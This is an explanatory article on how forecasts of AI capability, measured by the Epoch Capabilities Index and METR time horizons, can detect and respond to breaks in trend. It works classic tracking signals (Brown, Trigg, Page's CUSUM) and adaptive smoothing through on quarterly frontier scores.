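# How AI capability forecasts should respond to sudden breaks in trend

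## What counts as a break in trend, and why does its kind matter?

Most forecasts of AI capability extrapolate from past performance. A forecaster scores each model, plots the scores against release dates, fits a line and extends it. This works as long as the process behind the scores continues at the same pace. When the scores jump or start to climb faster, the extended line no longer fits them, and the forecaster has to decide whether to keep the line, shift it or change its slope. People who forecast sales and economic series have faced the same decision for decades and developed most of the methods for making it.

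A *break in trend* is a lasting change in the process behind a series, after which forecasts from the old trend line are too high or too low on average. A surprising score can also be a fluke or the result of a recalibrated test. These can look the same as a real break when the score first appears, but they imply very different forecasts.

### From scores to a forecast

Measuring a trend requires a score that stays comparable for years. Single benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) rarely provide one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near full marks and the test can no longer distinguish between them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks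 as 41, while the edition that Epoch AI computed with models up to June 2026 uses more than 50.

Different models have taken different tests, so the index borrows from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. With $C_m$ for the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ for the difficulty of benchmark $b$ and $s_b$ for the steepness of that benchmark,

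$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

The capability $C_m$ is the ECI. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. In Epoch AI's worked example, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4, so a model at ECI 140 should score about 25%, a model at 145 about 48%, and a model at 150 about 72%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses together from benchmark results alone, and reports each model's ECI as the mean of a range of plausible values. For Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model of June 2026, it reports 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

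Epoch fixes the ECI scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It also says that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

The second measure, a model's *time horizon*, is the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured as the time a skilled person needs, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, knows or estimates for each task. Most of the tasks are in software. Epoch AI lists 50% horizons from METR's original task suite of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 39 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 137 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). No straight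 line fits these values when they are plotted in minutes, so forecasters plot their logarithms, where a straight line means a constant doubling time. From GPT-4 to GPT-5 the horizon grew about 26-fold, or 4.7 doublings in 29 months, which is about one doubling every six months.

With either measure, forecasters usually discard most of the models before fitting a trend line. Many releases are small or cheap by design, so a line through all of them would describe the average product. Forecasters mostly want the *frontier series*, the best score reached by any model up to each date. In its data of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fits a line through 13 reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), each of which had the highest score among such models when it came out. The line rises 14 ECI points a year. Extended to 1 January 2027, it reaches 170.0, and the 90%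 prediction interval for a new frontier model on that date runs from 166.2 to 176.4.

Epoch builds that interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the scores and adding the scatter of models around the line. The interval therefore allows for error in the scores and in the estimated slope, but not for a change in slope after the last observation, which is the case that matters here.

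The *forecast error* is the observed value minus the value forecast before anyone saw it, so a positive error means that AI outperformed the forecast. Measuring a score's distance from a line fitted to data that includes that score is a less strict test, because including the score pulls the line towards it.

### One surprise, five explanations

Suppose a model released on 22 October 2026 has an ECI of 173.2. Epoch's trend line is at 167.2 on that day, so the forecast error is +6.0, and the model lands just above the 90% interval's upper edge of 173.1. What has happened?

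An apparent break may be only an *outlier*, a single value far from the trend, after which the series returns to the old line. The benchmarks may have happened to suit the model, or its developer may have tuned the model to them. Outliers look different in a frontier series because it is a running maximum and cannot fall. After a freak high score, the series stays flat until ordinary progress catches up, which at 14 points a year takes about five months for a 6-point surprise. A freak low score doesn't appear in the series because the previous leader keeps its place. For example, GPT-4 came out in March 2023 about 3 points above the line that Epoch AI later fitted to the leading non-reasoning models, and then held first place for 352 days, the longest lead in Epoch AI's record. Whether GPT-4 counts as an outlier is partly a matter of judgment, but a forecaster who had permanently raised the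 line by those 3 points would have been too high a year later.

The second candidate is a *level shift*, a one-off jump after which the series grows at its old rate from a higher level. A new training method would produce one if it gave every later model the same one-time gain. We can distinguish a level shift from an outlier over the next few months, because the scores of new leading models will continue along a line parallel to the old one and 6 points above it.

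A *slope change* is a lasting change in the rate of growth. It need not begin with a jump. If growth doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, the gap between the series and its old trend line widens by 14 points a year, so it takes about five months to reach 6 points. A sudden 6-point leap in a single release is therefore a slightly odd sign of a slope change. A forecaster who infers one from it is also assuming something else, such as that the new model will speed up the research behind its successors.

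Progress may also have been accelerating all along. With *steady curvature*, the slope rises a little every month, so the change has no date. A straight line fitted to a gentle curve fits well in the middle but falls behind at the end, which produces a run of positive errors much like the run after a slope change. The forecasts differ, because progress after a slope change follows a new straight line, while a curve keeps getting steeper. If the slope starts at 14 points a year and rises by 3 points a year each year, the gain over $h$ years is $14h + 1.5h^2$, which exceeds the straight line by 6 points after two years and 24 after four. Ruling out curvature takes a separate test. When Epoch AI dated an acceleration of the ECI frontier to April 2024, it compared two joined straight segments with one straight line and left smooth exponential growth for later analysis.

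Finally, an apparent break may come from a change in the measuring instrument rather than in the models. Epoch AI refits its whole index whenever new results come in, and warns that a model's score can change even when its own results have not. In the June 2026 edition, GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 had 161.0. By September, their scores were 161.7 and 162.5, which reversed their order. Refitting also changes the scores of old models, so a forecaster can check those first. The fix is to recompute the whole series on the new scale, since a line fitted to old scores shouldn't be used to forecast new ones.

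### What each reading does to a two-year forecast

In the earlier example of the model of 22 October 2026, the old trend line is at 167.2 and rises 14 points a year. If that trend continued, it would reach 195.2 in October 2028. The table gives the forecast for that date under each of the first three readings.

| Reading of the 6-point surprise | Forecast for October 2028 | Added to the old forecast |
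|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 195.2 | 0 |
| Level shift | 201.2 | 6 |
| Slope doubles to 28 points a year | 223.2 | 28 |

Six points are 6/14 of a year's progress, so a level shift brings every future milestone forward by about five months and then does no more. A doubled slope adds 14 points in the first year and another 14 in the second, and the gap keeps widening for as long as the new slope lasts. (The last row starts from the old line. A forecaster who keeps the jump as well as doubling the slope adds 34 points.)

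The differences look even larger in working time. If the launch-time rate of 5 ECI points per doubling still held, which is uncertain, a level shift of 6 points would make the time horizon in 2028 about 2.3 times as long as previously forecast, and a difference of 28 points would make it nearly 50 times as long. The same observation is therefore compatible with no revision and with one that would change most plans built on the forecast, and we can't tell from the size of the surprise which is right.

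The forecast's horizon also matters. A doubled slope adds little more than one point after a month, so a forecaster who only needs next month's value is better off asking whether the jump will persist. In a two-year forecast, the slope matters far more than anything else.

### A series to try the methods on

Developers release models at irregular intervals, and Epoch AI finds that the leading models since GPT-4 have held first place for a median of about seven weeks. Many standard forecasting methods are designed for evenly spaced values. Taking the best ECI score at the end of each quarter gives eleven evenly spaced values, from the last quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2026.

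| Quarter | Leading model | Example series | Quarterly gain | September 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | | 126.2 |
| Q1 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.9 | 1.1 | 126.5 |
| Q2 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 3.1 | 130.0 |
| Q3 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 | 136.6 |
| Q4 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.1 | 142.7 |
| Q1 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.9 | 2.2 | 144.6 |
| Q2 2025 | o3-pro | 148.0 | 3.1 | 147.5 |
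| Q3 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.0 | 150.0 |
| Q4 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | 4.7 | 155.1 |
| Q1 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | 3.2 | 158.6 |
| Q2 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 4.6 | 162.5 |

The example series mixes editions of Epoch AI's data, which inflates the final gain. Nine of the first ten values match the June 2026 edition to the decimal. The exception is o3-pro, listed at 148.0, which lies between the 147.5 in the September edition and the 148.75 in an edition with data to December 2025. The last value, 162.5, comes from the September edition. The gain for the second quarter of 2026 is 3.4 points within the June edition, from 157.9 to 161.3, and 3.9 within the September edition, but the table shows 4.6. About one point of that 4.6 comes from recalibration, so it is not a sign of acceleration.

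Quarterly gains can also depend on which side of a quarter-end a release falls. The September table dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025. If Google had released the same model a day later, the gains for the first two quarters of 2025 would have been 0 and 5.3 instead of 2.2 and 3.1.

For comparison, a trend of 14 points a year amounts to 3.5 points a quarter. The two gains in late 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1, stand out. A forecaster at the end of that year had seen quarterly gains of 1.1 and 3.1 points, a pace of 8.4 points a year, followed by gains of 6.6 and 6.1, a pace of 25.4. If the forecaster had treated the last two gains as outliers and extended the old pace from 130.0, the forecast for mid-2026 would have been 146.8. Treating them as a level shift and extending the old pace from 142.7 would have produced a forecast of 155.3, and treating them as the new slope would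 have produced 180.8. These are crude calculations, with each slope taken from two quarters, but the 34-point spread comes entirely from how the forecaster interprets the two large gains. The series reached 162.5. The rise in level was permanent, and the pace afterwards was about 13 points a year, faster than in early 2024 and roughly half the pace of the two large quarters.

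## How can a forecaster tell that errors are no longer chance?

The two large ECI gains of late 2024 might have been chance, since every forecast is sometimes too low. A monitoring scheme turns the errors into a running score and raises an alarm when positive errors have been numerous or large enough to push the score past a set limit.

The simplest scheme checks each error on its own against a fixed limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution around zero, a limit of two standard deviations in either direction gives a false alarm about once every 22 periods. If the process then shifts so that the errors centre on two standard deviations above zero, half of them exceed the limit, and the alarm comes after two periods on average. Raising the limit to three standard deviations cuts false alarms to about one every 370 periods, but increases the average wait for the true alarm to about six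 periods. In all monitoring schemes, a lower limit catches breaks sooner but raises more false alarms.

Checking errors one at a time works badly when the shift is small. With the three-standard-deviation limit, a lasting shift of one standard deviation takes about 44 periods to detect. Adding up successive errors works better, because chance errors tend to cancel while a bias accumulates.

### Brown's running sum

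R. G. Brown's tracking signal, which stock controllers have used since the 1960s, divides the sum of all errors so far by their typical size:

$$C_t = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_t}{M_t}$$

$M_t$ is the mean absolute deviation (MAD), the average size of the errors regardless of sign. Four errors of typical size in the same direction bring the signal from 0 to 4, roughly the usual limit. SAP's *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model* gives the same ratio for the company's business software, and *Monitoring the Selected MRP Forecast Model* (2008), a guide to that software, puts the default limit at 4.00. When a user changes the forecast model, the software resets the error total to zero.

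To see why it has to, take a forecast made by exponential smoothing, which adds a fixed share $\alpha$ of each error to the next forecast:

$$F_{t+1} = F_t + \alpha e_t$$

If the series steps up by $d$, the next errors are on average $d$, $(1-\alpha)d$, $(1-\alpha)^2d$ and so on, which add up to $d/\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the forecast gradually catches up with the series, but the sum of errors settles at $5d$. Brown's signal can therefore stay above its limit long after the forecast has caught up, unless someone resets the sum.

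Rearranging the smoothing formula shows that the sum of errors equals $(F_{t+1}-F_1)/\alpha$, the distance the forecast has moved since the start, divided by $\alpha$. This helps explain the finding in *Using false alarms to improve forecast accuracy* (1991) that even a false alarm correctly indicates a biased forecast. In a false alarm, the process has not changed, but a run of chance errors has pulled the forecast away from it, and the bias can last for some time if nobody corrects it.

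A fixed trend line creates a different problem, because it doesn't move towards the data. The sum of $n$ independent errors has a standard deviation $\sqrt{n}$ times that of a single error. For normal errors, one standard deviation is about 1.25 times the MAD, so the signal's standard deviation is about $1.25\sqrt{n}$. After ten periods that is close to 4, so an unbiased line has about a 31% chance of being outside the limits. *An analysis of a widely used version of the CUSUM tracking signal* (2014) identifies a flaw of this kind in the version that divides by the plain average of the absolute errors. Even with independent, normal errors, that version can indicate bias in an unbiased forecast.

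### Trigg's smoothed error

In 1964 D. W. Trigg replaced the sum with an average in which old errors fade. With a smoothing constant $\beta$ for the errors,

$$E_t = \beta e_t + (1-\beta)E_{t-1}, \qquad M_t = \beta |e_t| + (1-\beta)M_{t-1}, \qquad T_t = \frac{E_t}{M_t}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1, the latest error has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09 and the one before that 0.081. Errors of opposite sign offset each other in $E$ but not in $M$, so $T$ lies between −1 and 1 as long as the starting $E$ is no larger than the starting $M$. A value near 1 means almost all the recent errors were positive. Baylor University's *Monitoring and Revising Forecasts* puts the limit at 0.5 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and at 0.74 when $\beta$ is 0.2. The second limit is higher because a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on the last few errors, which makes $T$ swing more.

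Trigg's signal recovers without a reset. As the forecast catches up, the new errors shrink, and each old error loses a tenth of its weight every period, so $T$ drifts back towards zero. (The signal can also set $\alpha$ itself, which is the idea behind one form of adaptive smoothing.)

This fading means the signal may return to normal before it raises an alarm. With $\alpha$ at 0.2 and $\beta$ at 0.1, a step of size $d$ raises $E$ by an average of $(0.9^n-0.8^n)d$ after $n$ periods. This increase peaks at $0.27d$ in the sixth period. For a step of one standard deviation, $T$ therefore reaches only about 0.3 on average, and it needs some help from chance to reach 0.5.

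### Page's rule

E. S. Page's CUSUM rule (short for cumulative sum), published in 1954 for industrial inspection, also accumulates errors but subtracts a fixed *allowance* $k$ each time and never lets the sum fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - k), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t > h$$

A second sum, with the sign of the errors reversed, looks for downward shifts. The allowance is usually half the shift the user wants to detect, so ordinary errors pull the sum back towards zero and a bias larger than the allowance drives it upwards. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the allowance is 0.5 and the threshold $h$ is 4, a lasting shift of 1 adds 0.5 a period on average and takes about eight periods to reach the threshold. A shift of 2 takes about three. After an alarm, the user restarts the sum from zero.

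The zero floor helps Page's sum detect an acceleration in AI progress that follows a slow period. Suppose progress is slower than forecast for two years and then faster. By the time it speeds up, Brown's sum is well below zero, and the new positive errors first have to cancel the old negative ones. Page's sum is at or near zero at that point, so it has no such backlog to cancel. Much of the forecasting literature also calls Brown's sum a CUSUM, although it has neither an allowance nor a floor.

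An alarm from any of these rules doesn't identify the kind of break. Harrison and Davies's *The Use of Cumulative Sum (Cusum) Techniques* (1964) examines how to distinguish a change in trend from a change in the average level of demand. When errors are measured against a fixed line, their running sum climbs in a straight line after a level shift and curves upwards after a slope change. With noisy data, it takes several more observations to tell the two shapes apart.

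In *Online Detection of Forecast Model Inadequacies Using Forecast Errors* (2025), Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov update this idea by applying sequential changepoint tests to the forecast errors instead of the original series. These tests check after each new observation whether the process has changed. They use the errors because forecasting models have become so complex that changes are hard to identify by modelling the series directly. Errors are available for any model, so the same approach could monitor forecasts that a panel of experts makes by judgment.

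### How long the signals take

Gardner (1985), in *CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes*, compared Brown's sum with Trigg's smoothed error on 1,000 simulated series. Each series had a constant level and variance until period 21, when Gardner added a step of up to three standard deviations. He set the limits so that each signal would raise a false alarm about once in 100 periods, and then counted the periods until it detected the step. These are his averages with $\alpha$ at 0.2 and $\beta$ at 0.1:

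| Step, in standard deviations | Brown's sum (limit 4.83) | Trigg's smoothed error (limit 0.405) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 100.7 | 100.0 |
| 0.5 | 20.2 | 76.0 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 27.1 |
| 1.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 2.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Brown's sum detects small steps much faster than the smoothed-error signal, but the two differ little for steps of two standard deviations or more. Gardner attributes this to the smoothed-error signal's early recovery. He recommends the sum for expensive or fast-moving goods, where even a small change in demand needs action, and the smoothed error for cheap ones. In quarterly data, a wait of eight periods is two years, and a wait of 27 is almost seven.

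The customary limits also allow different rates of false alarms. In Gardner's six combinations of smoothing constants, Brown's signal needed limits between 4.05 and 6.33 to keep false alarms to one in 100 periods, so the usual limit of 4 gives more than that. For Trigg's signal with $\beta$ at 0.1, the limits were between 0.36 and 0.47, so the usual 0.5 gives fewer. This is partly why Brown's signal at 4 is more sensitive than Trigg's at 0.5.

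McClain reached the opposite ranking in *Dominant tracking signals* (1988). He argued that the smoothed error is substantially better than the unweighted sum by his own criteria, that earlier studies used inadequate performance measures, and that the published limits can give false-alarm rates substantially different from the stated ones. The rankings conflict partly because researchers don't agree on how to define the number of periods before a signal goes off, as *Pitfalls in simulation-based evaluation of forecast monitoring schemes* (1988) points out.

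Later studies did not settle which signal is best. Krishnamurthy (2006), in *A comparison of the relative efficiency of tracking signals in forecast control*, tested five signals on 1,000 simulated series with steps of one to three standard deviations. A signal based on autocorrelation, the tendency of each error to resemble the previous one, performed best in most settings, but a backward version of the cumulative sum did better in one. Alstrom and Madsen (1996), in *Tracking Signals in Inventory Control-Systems*, simulated stocks of items whose demand had trends and seasons. They judged three signals by the costs of holding, ordering and running short rather than by detection time, and used the results to draw up guidelines for using the signals.

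That seems the right measure for AI forecasts too. A government agency that needs a year to prepare for more capable systems may accept several false alarms to avoid one late alarm. A researcher who publishes a new forecast after every alarm might want a higher limit.

### The signals on the quarterly ECI gains

The figures in the next table are calculated from Epoch AI's scores and were not published by Epoch. The calculations use the quarterly gains of the example series and a first forecast of 2.0 points a quarter. They keep $\alpha$ fixed at 0.2 and $\beta$ at 0.1, and start with $E = 0$ and $M = 1$. Brown's signal uses the same $M$ and is never reset.

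| Quarter | Gain | Forecast | Error | $M$ | Trigg's $T$ | Brown's signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 1.1 | 2.00 | −0.90 | 0.99 | −0.09 | −0.9 |
| Q2 2024 | 3.1 | 1.82 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Q3 2024 | 6.6 | 2.08 | 4.52 | 1.37 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Q4 2024 | 6.1 | 2.98 | 3.12 | 1.54 | 0.49 | 5.2 |
| Q1 2025 | 2.2 | 3.60 | −1.40 | 1.53 | 0.35 | 4.3 |
| Q2 2025 | 3.1 | 3.32 | −0.22 | 1.40 | 0.33 | 4.6 |
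| Q3 2025 | 2.0 | 3.28 | −1.28 | 1.39 | 0.21 | 3.7 |
| Q4 2025 | 4.7 | 3.02 | 1.68 | 1.42 | 0.30 | 4.8 |
| Q1 2026 | 3.2 | 3.36 | −0.16 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 5.1 |
| Q2 2026 | 4.6 | 3.33 | 1.27 | 1.29 | 0.36 | 6.1 |

In the fourth quarter of 2024, $E$ is 0.1 × 3.12 plus 0.9 times its previous value of 0.495, which makes 0.757. Dividing by $M$, now 1.544, gives $T$ its peak value of 0.49, just below the customary limit of 0.5. A forecaster using that limit would have recorded no break, despite the two largest gains in the series.

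Brown's signal crosses 4 in the same quarter. Page's rule also raises an alarm that quarter if its allowance and threshold are based on the starting $M$. A MAD of 1 implies a standard deviation of about 1.25, so an allowance of half a standard deviation is 0.625 and a threshold of four standard deviations is 5. The sum goes from 0 to 0.7, 4.6 and 7.0. Trigg's signal would also have crossed its limit that quarter if the limit had been Gardner's 0.405.

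Trigg's signal then falls to 0.21 within three quarters, while Brown's stays near or above 4 until the end because the forecast remains well above the 2.0 it started from. If the forecaster resets the sum after the first alarm, Brown's signal never gets beyond −2.1 and raises no further alarms.

A lower limit of 0.35 on Trigg's signal would have caught the change sooner, in the third quarter of 2024. But it would also have set off a second alarm in the second quarter of 2026, only because that quarter's gain of 4.6 mixes two editions of the index. With the September edition's gain of 3.9, $T$ would have been 0.32, below the limit.

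### How the starting values change the verdict

After four quarters, the starting value of $M$ still makes up 66% of the weight in $M$ (0.9 to the fourth power), and the four observed errors make up the rest. Whether there is an alarm at the end of 2024 therefore depends largely on the forecaster's initial guess about the normal size of errors.

| Starting $M$ | Trigg's $T$, Q4 2024 | Brown's signal, Q4 2024 |
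|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 6.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.49 | 5.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 4.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.34 | 3.6 |

Trigg's signal crosses 0.5 if $M$ starts below about 0.95, and Brown's crosses 4 if $M$ starts below about 1.7. Errors from 2023 suggest starting $M$ at 2. GPT-4 led through the last three quarters of that year, so the frontier series gained nothing, and a forecast gain of 2.0 points would have been 2 points too high each quarter. With $M$ starting at 2, neither signal raises an alarm.

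Gardner flagged this start-up problem and left it for further research. He called it dangerous to smooth the errors with a very small constant without a good initial estimate of the MAD. He writes that an estimate that is too low slows detection, but this appears to be reversed. Since $M$ is the denominator, a low estimate inflates the signal and speeds up both true and false alarms.

The result also depends on the first forecast. Epoch AI puts the trend of non-reasoning models at 6 points a year, or 1.5 a quarter. Starting from 1.5 instead of 2.0, with $M$ at 1, gives a $T$ of 0.55 in the fourth quarter of 2024, which is an alarm. Nobody could have known that trend in early 2024, because Epoch fitted it to models released up to February 2025. With the scores from Epoch's September 2026 edition and the original starting values, $T$ peaks at 0.45. Whether $T$ passes the customary limit therefore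 depends on choices that a careful forecaster could make either way.

### What the limits assume

The false-alarm rates assume, among other things, that errors before the break are independent. Sums and smoothed averages reach their limits more often than those rates imply if errors tend to come in runs. The two large gains of late 2024 both came from OpenAI's first family of reasoning models, so they are closer to one surprise than to two independent ones. Measurement error has the opposite effect. When the index overrates the leading model by a point, that quarter's gain is a point too high, and a later gain is a point too low once a correctly rated model takes the lead. The two errors partly cancel, which makes false alarms rarer but can also hide a small shift.

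The schemes also assume constant variance. If gains become more erratic around the same average, a fixed threshold such as Page's produces more false alarms until the user recalculates it. Trigg's $M$ adapts, but with $\beta$ at 0.1 it takes about seven periods to move halfway to the new level.

Finally, the forecast must have been unbiased before the break. If it started too low, results will tend to exceed it from the first quarter, and an old mistake rather than a new development will cause the alarm. The ECI example can't rule this out because its first forecast is based on so little history. Errors can also fall mostly on one side because developers report results selectively, even if the pace of progress hasn't changed.

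## How does adaptive smoothing change the forecast after a break?

Adaptive smoothing uses a formula to set how far each new observation moves the forecast. Each observation moves it a little while the forecast errors look random, and a lot once the errors are mostly in the same direction. The formula does this by adjusting the smoothing constant used in ordinary exponential smoothing. An alarm doesn't change the forecast, so someone still has to decide how far to move it.

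### A weighted average of the past

Simple exponential smoothing moves the forecast by a share $\alpha$ of each error. Substituting each earlier forecast in turn, with $X_t$ for the observed value, gives

$$F_{t+1} = \alpha X_t + \alpha(1-\alpha)X_{t-1} + \alpha(1-\alpha)^2X_{t-2} + \dots$$

The forecast is therefore a weighted average of all the values so far, with weights that shrink by the same proportion with each period further back. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the latest value has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16 and the one before that 0.128. After ten periods, the forecaster's initial guess still has 11% of the weight.

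*Exponential Smoothing Forecasting* (Gerbing, 2024) calls exponential smoothing perhaps the most widely used forecasting method. Brown developed it during the Second World War to track submarines for the US Navy. *Exponential smoothing* (Gardner, 2005) reports that the Navy later adopted it for spare parts because it required less stored data than a moving average.

With a larger $\alpha$, the forecast follows a change sooner but also follows more of the noise. On a series with a constant average and independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the forecast varies around the average with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$. That is $0.33\sigma$ when $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $0.58\sigma$ when it is 0.5. Textbooks commonly suggest values between 0.1 and 0.3.

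With any $\alpha$ below 1, the forecast lags a steadily rising series by more than one period's gain. If the series rises by $b$ each period, the forecast eventually rises by $b$ too. Each rise in the forecast equals $\alpha$ times the error, so the error settles at $b/\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the forecast for an ECI frontier that gains 3.5 points a quarter would stay 17.5 points too low, which is five quarters of progress. Smoothing the quarterly gains instead of the scores avoids this lag, as long as the gains themselves have no trend.

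The lag is easy to reintroduce by accident. In *Further Notes on Lagging Forecasts*, Gardner recalls finding 23 errors in journal articles and textbooks. All were in smoothing formulas for linear trends and made the forecasts lag.

### Separate estimates of level and slope

Charles Holt removed the lag in 1957 by smoothing two quantities, the current level $L$ of the series and its slope $b$. In the error-correction form that Gardner gives, with a second constant $\gamma$ for the slope,

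$$L_t = L_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + \alpha e_t, \qquad b_t = b_{t-1} + \alpha\gamma e_t$$

The forecast for $m$ periods ahead is $L_t + m\,b_t$. In the earlier example, a model scores 173.2 in October 2026 against a forecast of 167.2, on a trend of 3.5 points a quarter. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\gamma$ at 0.2, the 6-point error raises the level estimate by 3 points to 170.2 and the slope by 0.6 to 4.1. The forecast for October 2028, eight quarters ahead, becomes 203.0. This is 7.8 points above the old forecast, compared with 6 for a pure level shift and 28 for a doubled slope.

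Holt's method splits every forecast error between level and slope in the same proportions, whatever caused it. If the 6 points were a level shift, the next few errors are still positive and raise the slope estimate further, until it is almost 0.9 points a quarter too high. The forecasts overshoot by the fourth quarter and are 1.3 points too high by the sixth. If instead the true slope doubles, from 3.5 to 7 points a quarter, the slope estimate rises by only about half that increase in the first year. McClain and Thomas (1973), in *Response-Variance Tradeoffs in Adaptive Forecasting*, found that commonly used smoothing constants fall in a range where such forecasts oscillate.

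A long forecast multiplies any mistake in the slope. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, limited that damage with a *damped trend*, in which the slope fades by a factor $\phi$ each period:

$$F_{t+m} = L_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^m)\,b_t$$

With $\phi$ at 0.9, eight quarters of growth count as 5.1 and an endless future counts as 9. Starting from a level of 170.2 and a slope of 4.1, the forecast for October 2028 is 191.2, lower than the forecast before the surprise, and no later forecast exceeds 207.1. (The full method also multiplies the old slope by $\phi$ at each update.)

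This caution has worked well on large collections of mostly business and economic data. On 1,001 series from a forecasting competition, Gardner found that applying a damped trend to every series gave an average error of 16.2%, against 17.6% for choosing the best-fitting of 24 models for each series. At 18 periods ahead, the average errors were 21.7% and 29.0%. In a simulation of a US Navy system with more than 50,000 items, the damped trend cut the delay in filling back-orders by 19% compared with simple smoothing.

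Gardner and McKenzie explained the success of damped-trend forecasts with a model whose parameters may change smoothly or suddenly, so a current trend may not last. AI progress may or may not fade in the same way, and a forecaster who copies the damping from sales data assumes that it does.

### Trigg and Leach's rule

Holt's constants stay fixed, so the response to a surprise is the same in the middle of a calm decade as it is after a run of large errors. In 1967 Trigg and A. G. Leach let the tracking signal set the constant. Because Trigg's $T$ lies between −1 and 1, its size can serve directly as a smoothing constant. The rule has four steps each period:

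1. Subtract the forecast from the observed value to get the error $e_t$.
2. Update the smoothed error $E_t$ and the smoothed absolute error $M_t$ with the constant $\beta$, as for the tracking signal.
3. Set $\alpha_t = |E_t|/M_t$.
4. Make the next forecast, $F_{t+1} = F_t + \alpha_t e_t$.

The smoothing weight $\alpha$ stays low when forecast errors alternate in sign, but approaches 1 when they all have the same sign, which moves the next forecast almost all the way to the latest value. This adjustment is automatic and doesn't depend on crossing a threshold or on someone responding to an alarm.

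The rule makes the forecast noisier even when the series is perfectly stable. With independent, normal errors, $|T|$ averages roughly $\sqrt{\beta/(2-\beta)}$, which is about a third when $\beta$ is 0.2. So $\alpha$ fluctuates around a value above the usual textbook range, and the forecast follows noise that a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.1 would mostly filter out.

### The rule on the quarterly ECI gains

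This trial on the ECI uses the ten quarterly gains of the example series. The first forecast is 2.0 points, $\beta$ is 0.2, $E$ starts at 0 and $M$ starts at 1. That forecast equals 8 points a year, roughly the pace Epoch AI later estimated for the period before April 2024. The fixed rule uses an $\alpha$ of 0.2 and the same first forecast. Like the tracking signals, these are calculations from Epoch's scores, not Epoch's own results.

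| Quarter | Gain | Error, fixed $\alpha$ | Adaptive forecast | Error, adaptive | Adaptive $\alpha$ after the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 1.1 | −0.90 | 2.00 | −0.90 | 0.18 |
| Q2 2024 | 3.1 | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.27 | 0.11 |
| Q3 2024 | 6.6 | 4.52 | 1.97 | 4.63 | 0.58 |
| Q4 2024 | 6.1 | 3.12 | 4.64 | 1.46 | 0.65 |
| Q1 2025 | 2.2 | −1.40 | 5.59 | −3.39 | 0.10 |
| Q2 2025 | 3.1 | −0.22 | 5.25 | −2.15 | 0.13 |
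| Q3 2025 | 2.0 | −1.28 | 4.97 | −2.97 | 0.36 |
| Q4 2025 | 4.7 | 1.68 | 3.90 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Q1 2026 | 3.2 | −0.16 | 4.10 | −0.90 | 0.33 |
| Q2 2026 | 4.6 | 1.27 | 3.81 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

Neither rule predicts the jump in the third quarter of 2024. The resulting 4.63-point error raises $\alpha$ from 0.11 to 0.58, and the adaptive forecast rises from 1.97 to 4.64. Its error in the following quarter is less than half that of the fixed rule. But the adaptive forecast then stays far too high through the first three quarters of 2025, and its mean absolute error over all ten quarters is 1.93 points, compared with 1.58 for the fixed rule.

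Part of the explanation is that the large gains stopped. An adaptive rule that assumes a burst of progress will continue will forecast too much progress when the burst ends, and no rule working from the gains alone could have predicted in December 2024 that the next quarter would bring 2.2 points.

The rule itself causes the slow recovery afterwards. At the end of 2024, $E$ was 1.10 because earlier errors had been positive. The next error was −3.39. It entered $E$ with a weight of one fifth, contributing −0.68, so $E$ fell to 0.20 while $M$ rose to 2.04. This cut $\alpha$ from 0.65 to 0.10, and an error of more than 3 points moved the forecast by only a third of a point. Had $\alpha$ stayed at 0.65, the next forecast would have been 3.4, close to the 3.1 that followed. Whenever errors change sign, $E$ has to pass through zero before it changes sign too. $\alpha$ is small while $E$ is near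 zero, so the forecast adjusts slowly when it most needs correcting.

Changing the settings shows how much depends on them.

| Rule | Error, Q4 2024 | Mean absolute error, ten quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\alpha$ of 0.1 | 3.61 | 1.59 |
| Fixed $\alpha$ of 0.2 | 3.12 | 1.58 |
| Fixed $\alpha$ of 0.5 | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| Repeat the last gain ($\alpha$ of 1) | −0.50 | 1.84 |
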